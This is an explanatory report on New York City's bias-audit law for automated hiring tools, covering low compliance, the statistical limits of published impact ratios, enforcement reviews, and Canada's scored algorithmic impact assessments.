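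The study found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5% of the sample, and notices to applicants from 13, about 3%. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had audits and 12 had notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Part of the shortfall may be because the audits were hard to find. Students often ran out of time without finding one, after clicking through 19 pages on average. Some employers put the documents in a website footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. The emails to employers brought in two reports that the students had missed.

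The sample also came from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, companies that offered many internships, and companies whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, so it was not representative of New York employers. Including the last group probably raised the 5% figure. Employers of graduates may also use more hiring software than, say, restaurants do, which would raise it further.

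### Why nobody can calculate a violation rate

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, and some of them are lawful, so the study doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The right-hand column below shows how the law and the city's rules apply to each reason.

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
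| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | No, but it must still put the audit online |
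| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since they must be "clear and conspicuous" |

This is the situation that the researchers call null compliance. The share of employers that visibly comply is easy to calculate, because it only requires counting audits: 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, or 5%. The violation rate needs a different denominator:

violation rate = covered employers without a posted audit ÷ all covered employers

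If the law covered only the 14 employers that posted audits, the violation rate was zero. If it covered 140, 126 were in violation, or 90%. If it covered all 267, the rate was 95%. The students' results are compatible with all three rates, even if the students overlooked nothing. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, but the researchers knew of no reliable estimate of how many employers use it, let alone how many use it in a way the law covers.

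The employers' answers don't establish whether they were following the law. Of the 26 that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check. One of the others said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. It may well have been following the law, but a searcher couldn't tell it apart from an employer that was ignoring the law.

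A posted audit does not prove that the law applied. One employer introduced its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt. Some companies seem to have wrongly believed they were exempt because, as they assured applicants, they did not rely solely on automated tools. The law also covers a tool that is only one factor in a decision if it carries the most weight.

### Why employers with poor results may keep quiet

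A low impact ratio does not violate Local Law 144, but a lawyer or a federal investigator could use it to build a discrimination case, especially if it is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 therefore has to choose between publishing evidence against itself and risking a fine from the city. Wright and colleagues think that company lawyers may well recommend risking the fine.

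In principle, not publishing an audit could cost an employer more than a lawsuit over bias. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 in the first federal settlement over bias in hiring software, which is less than a year of maximum fines under Local Law 144. But other lawsuits could cost far more, and employers pay the fines only if the city imposes them. Anyone can also cite a low impact ratio in a lawsuit once it is online.

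Some evidence suggests that employers hold back poor results. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule, whereas nearly all the impact ratios in the 2023 reports were above 0.8. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked why.

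None of this is conclusive. The auditors spoke from experience and gave no figures, and the employer that removed its report may have stopped using the tool. Published results could also look good because vendors adjusted their products to stay above 0.8. Wright and colleagues conclude that their data fit selective publication but cannot prove it.

Suppose the law covers 100 employers and 20 of them publish audits, 19 with ratios above 0.8. This could happen if 95 of the 100 had ratios above 0.8 and one in five employers published, whatever the result. It could also happen if only 50 had ratios above 0.8, and 19 of those published but just one of the other 50 did. Without some knowledge of why employers publish, a reader can infer only that between 19 and 99 of the 100 have ratios above 0.8, because the 80 that didn't publish could all be above that level or all below it. New York's published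 audits reveal even less, since nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

A regulator who used the published audits to decide whether to make 0.8 a legal minimum would expect hardly any employer to have to change its software. That would be correct in the first city and badly wrong in the second. Collecting more audits in the same way would not help, because they would be subject to the same selection.

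### Old audits disappear

A longer search found more audits but did not give a better idea of how many were missing. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The six researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites, comparing lists with other researchers, and refining their search terms as they learned how the reports were usually worded. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, some of which came from vendors or auditors rather than employers.

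Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or roughly ten firms. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applications. The difference doesn't measure violations, because some of the companies may not hire in New York, and although tracking software often includes automated scoring, a company may use it only to store applications.

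The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. An employer that keeps using a covered tool needs a new audit every year, so some of the employers behind the other 12 may have let their audits lapse. Others may have dropped the tool, given it less weight in hiring decisions or posted the new report where the researchers missed it. A few audits from late 2023 would not yet have expired when the search ended.

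When employers or auditors did post a new audit, they often put it at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. This seems to be legal, because the city's rules require employers to post only the most recent audit. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies once they noticed this, but they still had to drop one report from their dataset because it disappeared from its website before they had properly preserved it. Without such private archives, nobody could tell whether a tool's impact ratios had improved since the previous year, which is one of the first things a regulator would want to know before setting a limit.

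Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central repository, a standard format and the preservation of old audits. These measures would solve the problem of searching for audits and most of the problem of tracking changes, but not null compliance, since an employer that considered itself exempt would still file nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest addressing null compliance by covering every tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Lawmakers could also require employers to register all such tools and give reasons for any exemption they claim, so that regulators would at least have a list of exemptions to check.

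### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted their results. The city had mostly not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or asked its technology office for help.

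The gap between one and 17 shows that someone can have a published audit and still not know whether it meets the legal requirements. It is not evidence about employers that published no audit, because the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and ACLU researchers had compiled, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that offers bias audits, which would benefit from stricter enforcement. The 17 are also only potential violations, and one company could account for several.

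Hoodline (2026) reported that the city had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the two years under review. State auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 information line. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Better call routing would help somewhat, but applicants rarely know whether a tool has scored them or how much the score counted, so most people with grounds for a complaint would never find out.

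Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to do so, while the state auditors concluded that it could have but rarely did. The law's enforcement section partly supports the auditors, since it lets the city's lawyers take violations to court and does not mention complaints.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The claim about non-compliance is hard to dispute, since a missing audit isn't evidence of a violation, but there is also no evidence that most employers comply. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of published audits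 and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. The changes it accepted would therefore mainly improve its oversight of employers that already publish audits.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department got new leadership within weeks of the state's review. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner. The new administration began with other consumer issues. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes two early executive orders, one on hidden fees and one on subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

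Early in the year, DCWP announced that it had sued three employment agencies over a different problem, illegal advance fees charged to job seekers. It said one agency had to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties and almost $1 million in restitution. The penalties alone are about four times the theoretical yearly maximum under Local Law 144.

City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department, with an online portal for complaints. Supporters presented the bill as a response to weak enforcement of Local Law 144.

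By the autumn Levine was putting more emphasis on AI. In a speech shortly before an October council hearing, the commissioner set out a strategy that relied on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. It is unclear whether any of this has yet led to a penalty under Local Law 144.

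WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DLA Piper suggests that they also record how much weight each tool's output carries in practice. These inventories would contain much of what outsiders need to work out how many employers the law covers, but companies have no duty to publish them. DLA Piper also suggests a privileged review of existing audits. Lawyers conduct such a review under rules that generally let the client keep their advice confidential.

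## What the New York hiring audits measured

The bias audits that employers publish in New York consist mostly of tables of one statistic, the impact ratio. Auditors are supposed to calculate it the same way, but they use samples of very different sizes and origins, and readers often can't find out which applicants were counted. This makes the ratio harder to turn into a legal limit than the shared method suggests.

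### How an impact ratio works

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool advances at some step in hiring, such as from résumé screening to an interview. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

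Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and then divides as before. Audits must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, an audit can contain 23 ratios.

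The women's ratio of 0.8 just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78. A tool can also have a high ratio and a large gap in rejections. One that advances 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.92 but rejects women five times as often as men.

### Sampling error

Even a tool that gave men and women identical chances would rarely produce a ratio of exactly 1, because luck affects who applies and who gets through. Statisticians usually work out the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio. For 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the standard error is

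√[(1 − 0.4)/40 + (1 − 0.5)/50] = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.8. It runs from about 0.59 to 1.09 when converted back into ratios. The results from these 200 applicants are therefore compatible with a tool that puts women at a serious disadvantage and with one that slightly favours them. With 100 times as many applicants, the interval would shrink to between 0.78 and 0.83, which still wouldn't show whether the tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8.

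US employment regulators look at statistical significance as well as the ratio of selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard by treating a tool as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates is too large to put down to chance. If 50 of 100 male applicants were selected, the number of women selected out of 100 would have to fall to 36 before the difference passed the usual significance test. New York's rules don't require auditors to publish a significance test or a confidence interval.

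Comparing every group with the most successful one adds to the noise. If a tool gave every applicant in 14 groups of 100 the same 50% chance of advancing, luck alone would typically leave the most successful group with a rate of about 58% and the least successful with about 42%, a ratio of around 0.7. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study of the firms that do New York's audits, raised a related problem. Discrimination analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before they see the data, and the auditor thought that picking the reference group afterwards ruined the statistics.

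The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, partly because small groups produce unreliable ratios. But reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the sample. An auditor must report a ratio for a group of four in a sample of 200, but may leave out a group of 19,000 in a sample of a million. In the 13 distinct reports from 2023 that *Null Compliance* analysed, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

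### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Suppose 50 more people apply for the job and don't state their sex. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of the calculation, so the women's ratio is still 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move a ratio. They assigned all of them to one group and considered two extremes, that the tool had rejected every one of them or advanced every one. They kept the other groups' rates as reported. If *s* is the number of people in the group known to have advanced, *n* the number known to have applied and *x* the number of unknowns, then

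*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

This puts the selection rate for women between 0.27 (40/150) and 0.60 (90/150). Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the real audits lacked the sex or race of at least some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds had a lower bound below 0.8. For groups with very few known members, such as Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, a small amount of missing data meant the true ratio could be almost anything.

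The researchers acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and presented the bounds as an illustration. They also tried assuming that the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the women's ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04. Across the real audits, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28% under this assumption. The researchers doubted this assumption too, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their details differ from people who give them. They preferred the original bounds, which are simpler and assume less about who the missing people are.

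Neither percentage estimates how many tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Even the 28% rests on the possibility that a tool rejected every unknown member of a group, which is unlikely. The bounds could also be wider, because the method holds the other groups' rates fixed. If the unknowns were 25 successful women and 25 rejected men, the women's rate would be 1.3 times the men's.

Auditors could easily narrow the range, because they usually know the tool's result for an applicant even if they don't know the applicant's sex. If 20 of the 50 unknown applicants advanced, the women's ratio would lie between 0.62 and 1.0 instead of between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report how many of the unknown applicants advanced.

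The city's rules forbid auditors to guess missing demographic details, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that people in the industry still infer sex and race from names. One client that had no data on sex assumed an even split between men and women, as in the US population. If the client then assigned a sex to each applicant at random, the selection rates for men and women would have been nearly equal no matter how the tool behaved.

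### Real records and invented ones

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from 31 organizations and covered tools from 22 vendors. The researchers counted each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit, so the 44 reports contained 116 audits. The law covers promotion as well as hiring, but they found no audit that dealt only with promotion.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how a tool had treated real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. The city allows test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit.

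Test data can be useful if they resemble real applications, such as matched résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. But some of the New York audits used a standard programming function to generate applicants' scores at random. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whether or not the tool is biased. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. One vendor's dashboard, also based only on test data, marked every result in green as "clear".

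### Pooled employers and jobs

When an audit uses historical data, the auditor may merge records from several employers that use the same tool, and from several kinds of job. The audit an employer posts on its website may therefore include little or no data on its own hiring, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much it included.

Merging employers' data can hide opposite disparities. Say a second employer uses the tool and advances 40 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.8 for women at the first employer and 0.8 for men at the second. Together they have advanced 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.

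A much larger dataset shows that this happens in practice. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play short online games. The applications dated from 2018 to 2022, covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and were not part of any Local Law 144 audit. Across all positions, the selection rate was 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

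To limit the role of chance, the researchers looked only at positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and they adjusted for the significant results that testing hundreds of positions will produce by luck. Without that adjustment, the figure would have been 17.6%. However, around 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the results come from one vendor with an unusual kind of test.

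Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, as federal guidelines from 1978 already do. They think the city's guidance may instead support pooling data, because its worked example appears to merge data from several employers. However, when results are separated, each ratio is based on fewer people and has a wider margin of error. An auditor could address this by publishing both the pooled and separate figures.

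*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found something similar at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But women's impact ratio was 0.786 for mid-salary job shortlists and 0.758 for full-time job shortlists. A New York auditor who merged all salary levels and working hours could easily have missed these gaps. The paper's claim that a New York audit would have missed them is too sweeping, because New York's audits measure the step at which a tool operates, which could be shortlisting.

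### Why the median is an odd cut-off

For tools that produce scores, the audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose an employer has 20 interview slots for 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 50 women score above the median, the scoring rates are equal and the audit ratio is 1. But if the top 20 are 15 men and five women, and the employer interviews only those 20, the women's ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33.

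The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to the median before finalizing the rules. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, one of the firms that conduct the audits. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range and to say which cut-offs employers use. Some reports on tools from the vendor HireVue already give results for more than one cut-off.

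### Duplicates and ratios above 1

Setting a limit from these audits would probably start with putting all the ratios in one table. Gerchick and colleagues did this and found that some of the results seemed to be the same analysis published several times. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical figures for HireVue tools. Other figures appeared twice within a single report, under different cut-offs. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" because the reports contain no explanation for them.

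Pooling, which the law allows, could plausibly explain the duplicates, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case. All the duplicates they identified were in audits by DCI Consulting Group. Timko and Schmidt, who summarized the state's review of the city's enforcement, work there. Whatever the cause, four employers that share one analysis provide only one piece of evidence about a tool, so an average that counted them separately would give HireVue's results too much weight.

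In the table, 54% of the audits also had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. In most of these cases, DCI had combined the data in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. One other audit divided by the highest rate among groups above the 2% limit, but a group below the limit had a higher rate.

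These numbers may be correct, but they mean something different. In the original example, using women as the reference group gives men a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, which describes the same gap as a ratio of 0.8 for women. Someone searching a combined table for values below 0.8 could miss a large gap if an auditor had reported it as a high ratio for the other group.

Even the meaning of "selected" varied. For HackerRank's plagiarism detector, it means flagged for suspected cheating, so a low selection rate is good for applicants. Gerchick and colleagues had to leave that tool and a similar one out of their analysis of ratios. They also found tables in which the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Some of these mismatches were probably due to rounding, but they couldn't explain others.

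Much of the basic information was also missing. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although employers have to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job, although the law doesn't explicitly require that information. Without a version number, they couldn't tell whether a change in a tool's ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from new software, new applicants or a new way of selecting the data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

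### How 96% and 53% can both be right

According to *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios in the 2023 reports were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. An audit with 20 ratios counts towards the 53% if just one is below 0.8.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect is. If auditors leave out a fifth of the 23 possible ratios, about 18 remain. Suppose each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8. The chance that at least one of them is below 0.8 is then

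1 − 0.96<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.52

The close match is partly luck. Ratios within an audit aren't independent, because a low ratio for Black applicants tends to come with low ratios for Black men or Black women. The 2023 figure is also a little uncertain, since *Null Compliance* counts nine low ratios among 386 measurements, which is closer to 2% than 4%. At that rate, only about a third of audits would contain a low ratio. The rest of the difference could come from the later sample, which was larger and included more vendors' reports.

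Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each breakdown separately, whether by sex, race or both combined. They found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the breakdowns, none of which was by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed few clear trends, as one might expect if small groups and chance produced many of the low ratios.

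For a regulator, choosing what the threshold applies to would matter as much as choosing the number. If every ratio in an audit had to reach 0.8, about half of the published audits would fail, including some audits of tools that treat everyone alike. Requiring only nine in ten ratios to reach 0.8 would probably fail far fewer, but a tool could then pass while consistently rejecting one small group.

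### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The rule is much older than hiring software. It appeared in California's guidelines on employee selection in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It gave officials a simple way to decide which employers to examine more closely.

An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still show that its selection method measures something the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Critics cited in *Null Compliance* consider the 0.8 threshold arbitrary and say it lacks robust empirical support. The rule has lasted because courts, employers and software developers are used to it.

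In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes it didn't intend. Bommasani and colleagues thought it was unclear how the order would affect employment policy.

New York's hiring audits use the four-fifths rule's calculation, but the law doesn't adopt the rule's threshold. According to the city's FAQ, the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool even if an audit finds that it has a disparate impact.

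The audits also offer little support for choosing 0.7 or 0.9 instead. To defend one of those limits, a regulator would need to know what applicants gain or lose as the ratio changes. That depends partly on whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and the audits don't track how anyone performs once hired. It also depends on how many people apply. In the original example, equal rates would have meant ten more successful women, but the same ratio at a large employer could affect thousands. Because Bommasani and colleagues had data for each position, they could estimate that equal rates in the positions with adverse impact would have meant 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants.

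The audits also omit results for hiring without the software. If a company's tool has a ratio of 0.75 and its human recruiters would produce 0.7, a minimum of 0.8 that made the company abandon the tool would leave applicants worse off. *Null Compliance* recommends that employers also report results for their selection process without the tool. It also suggests that lawmakers could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary and blunt one, but they could have done that in 2021 without any audits.

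### What auditors and employers think

Most of the auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues liked the law's aim but thought the law was a weak way to achieve it. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Another said that the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample the data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The auditors who mentioned this possibility said they would never do it.

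Getting the data was often the hardest part. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive records, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes kept the auditor from seeing the data. One auditor described clients who responded to poor results by insisting they had sent the wrong data. Another had clients who didn't record sex or ethnicity and so believed their tools couldn't be biased.

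*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who have produced New York reports, argues that a rigorous analysis has to cover, in addition to the ratios, how an organization controls the risk of disparate impact and how it decides which harms to address. A regulator would learn more about a company from such a review, but the results would be harder to compare between companies than ratios are, and auditors would have more work to do.

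Employers have said less in public. In comments on the draft rules, vendors and hiring platforms mostly complained that the law was too broad and burdensome, while civil-society groups wanted it to cover more. After the law took effect, some companies described their results very favourably. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked data on most applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

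After the state reviewed the city's enforcement, the law firm DLA Piper advised employers not to assume that an existing audit, or one supplied by a vendor, complied with the law.

The audits may still have helped companies internally. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work had given clients a single document about their system and a vocabulary for discussing it. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 can investigate its own tool, whether or not that ratio would be useful in a national dataset.

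### What the data can support

The published audits have a few limited uses. They show that some tools in use have reported ratios below 0.8 for some racial groups, so a regulator could reject a claim that the market had solved the problem. A low ratio based on many applicants and few unknowns is a reasonable starting point for an investigation. An employer choosing between two products can ask each vendor why its audit used test data or left out a group. The audits don't show how common low ratios are or whether tools are improving, and they give no reason to prefer one minimum ratio to another.

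Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future audit laws. Several would fix faults in the data directly, though each would leave something unresolved.

| Fault in the audits | Recommended change | What the change would leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can't tell whether a tool changed between audits | A tool identifier with a version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover | How much a vendor may alter a tool before it needs a new version number |
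| Results are scattered across documents and web pages in different layouts | One machine-readable format | Different choices of data behind identical-looking tables |
| Employers replace old audits with new ones | A public repository run by the enforcement agency, and a standard web address that includes the year | Employers that consider themselves exempt |
| Many applicants' sex or race is unknown | Results for the unknown applicants, and bounds on every ratio | The true ratio within those bounds |
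| Pooling and the median hide how employers use a tool | An account of how the auditor collected and merged the data, and results across the whole range of scores | Small samples for individual jobs |

The researchers also recommend that employers register an audit with the agency before they start using a covered tool. They want auditors to check for more kinds of discrimination, such as discrimination by age, disability and pregnancy, and to have better access to the systems. They concede that many of these changes would be difficult, partly because experts still disagree about how to audit algorithms, and that even all ten would probably not be enough.

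Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues much better data than any New York audit contains. The researchers could follow the same person from one application to another and see the score behind each recommendation. But they think their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, or from collecting applicants' race and sex at all. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access to vendors' data, like the one the European Union created for data held by very large online platforms.

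## What impact assessments and online platform audits record

An impact assessment is mostly a forecast, whereas New York's hiring audits report how a tool sorted real or simulated applicants. Canada's federal government turns the forecast into a score and uses thresholds on that score to determine which safeguards a department must adopt. These thresholds have been part of the mandate from the start, and completed assessments could in principle show whether they are set at the right levels.

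### How Canada scores an automated system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire about systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it, with points for each answer.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
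|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw score. Only a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

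Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims gets 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. To qualify for the 15% reduction, the department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62. With 62 points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 or fewer, the system stays in Level III.

The discount changes the level only of systems slightly above a cut-off. A Level III system can drop to Level II if its raw score is below about 59%, because 85% of 59% is about 50%.

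The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning tool for managing the employment insurance workload 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation points were too few to reduce the risk score, which stayed at 30, or about 18% of the current maximum. The tool was rated Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the public.

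### What the cut-offs are based on

The points are not units of harm. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would get 31%, and one with the maximum for data and no other points would get 33%, so both would be in Level II. Neither extreme is likely, because real systems get points in several parts of the questionnaire, but two systems can easily reach the same score for unrelated reasons.

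Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, not knowing the answer can lower the system's risk score and so reduce the safeguards required. If the department in the example didn't know the answers behind 10 of its 90 risk points, it would record 80 points, or 47%, and the system would move to Level II.

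The cut-offs divide the scale into four equal parts. The guide does not explain why or link them to the results of completed assessments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the tool's designers have updated the criteria, the requirements and the scoring algorithm. A previous edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guide had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. But nothing in the published guidance suggests that officials moved a cut-off because systems just below it had caused problems. The revisions make scores harder to compare across years, because 40% on the old questionnaire may not be equivalent to 40% on the new one.

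To check the cut-offs, officials would need to know what happened after the systems launched. They could, for example, compare how often people win appeals against decisions from Level I and Level III systems. If the rates were the same, either the questions or the cut-offs would need to change. The directive requires departments to monitor their systems, but the scores are based on what officials expect before launch. A comparison would also need many systems at each level, and Canada has published few assessments.

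### Few assessments, and no list of who owes one

An early account, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reported a total of 22 by August 2024, five years after Canada introduced the directive. Nearly half of these came from the immigration department.

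The government's first public register of AI, released in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Twenty-two is about 5% of 400, but that isn't a compliance rate, because the two counts are 15 months apart, the register includes early research projects, and many AI systems aren't used for administrative decisions. An outsider can't tell how many of the 400 needed an assessment, so this is another case of null compliance.

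The register may be incomplete too. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled it from existing sources, including published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. They could have missed systems that did not appear in any of these. In early 2026, the government held a public consultation on improving the register and planned to report the results in the fall, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

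There is less evidence about the quality of the assessments than about their number. A Treasury Board official told the World Privacy Forum that quality had improved but still varied, and that assessments were better when people from several disciplines worked on them. The official helps run the process, and these comments don't show how many answers were missing or wrong. At least one immigration lawyer uses the assessments, though, to understand how software affects decisions about clients.

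New York City has a similar problem with its inventory of government algorithms. City agencies report their own tools, and state auditors following up in 2026 on recommendations from 2023 found that the city still had no complete list. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes the city's reply that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Agencies may have been using more algorithms or reporting more of those they already had. The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the tools and take complaints, but by late summer it had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

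### Colorado's duty never took effect

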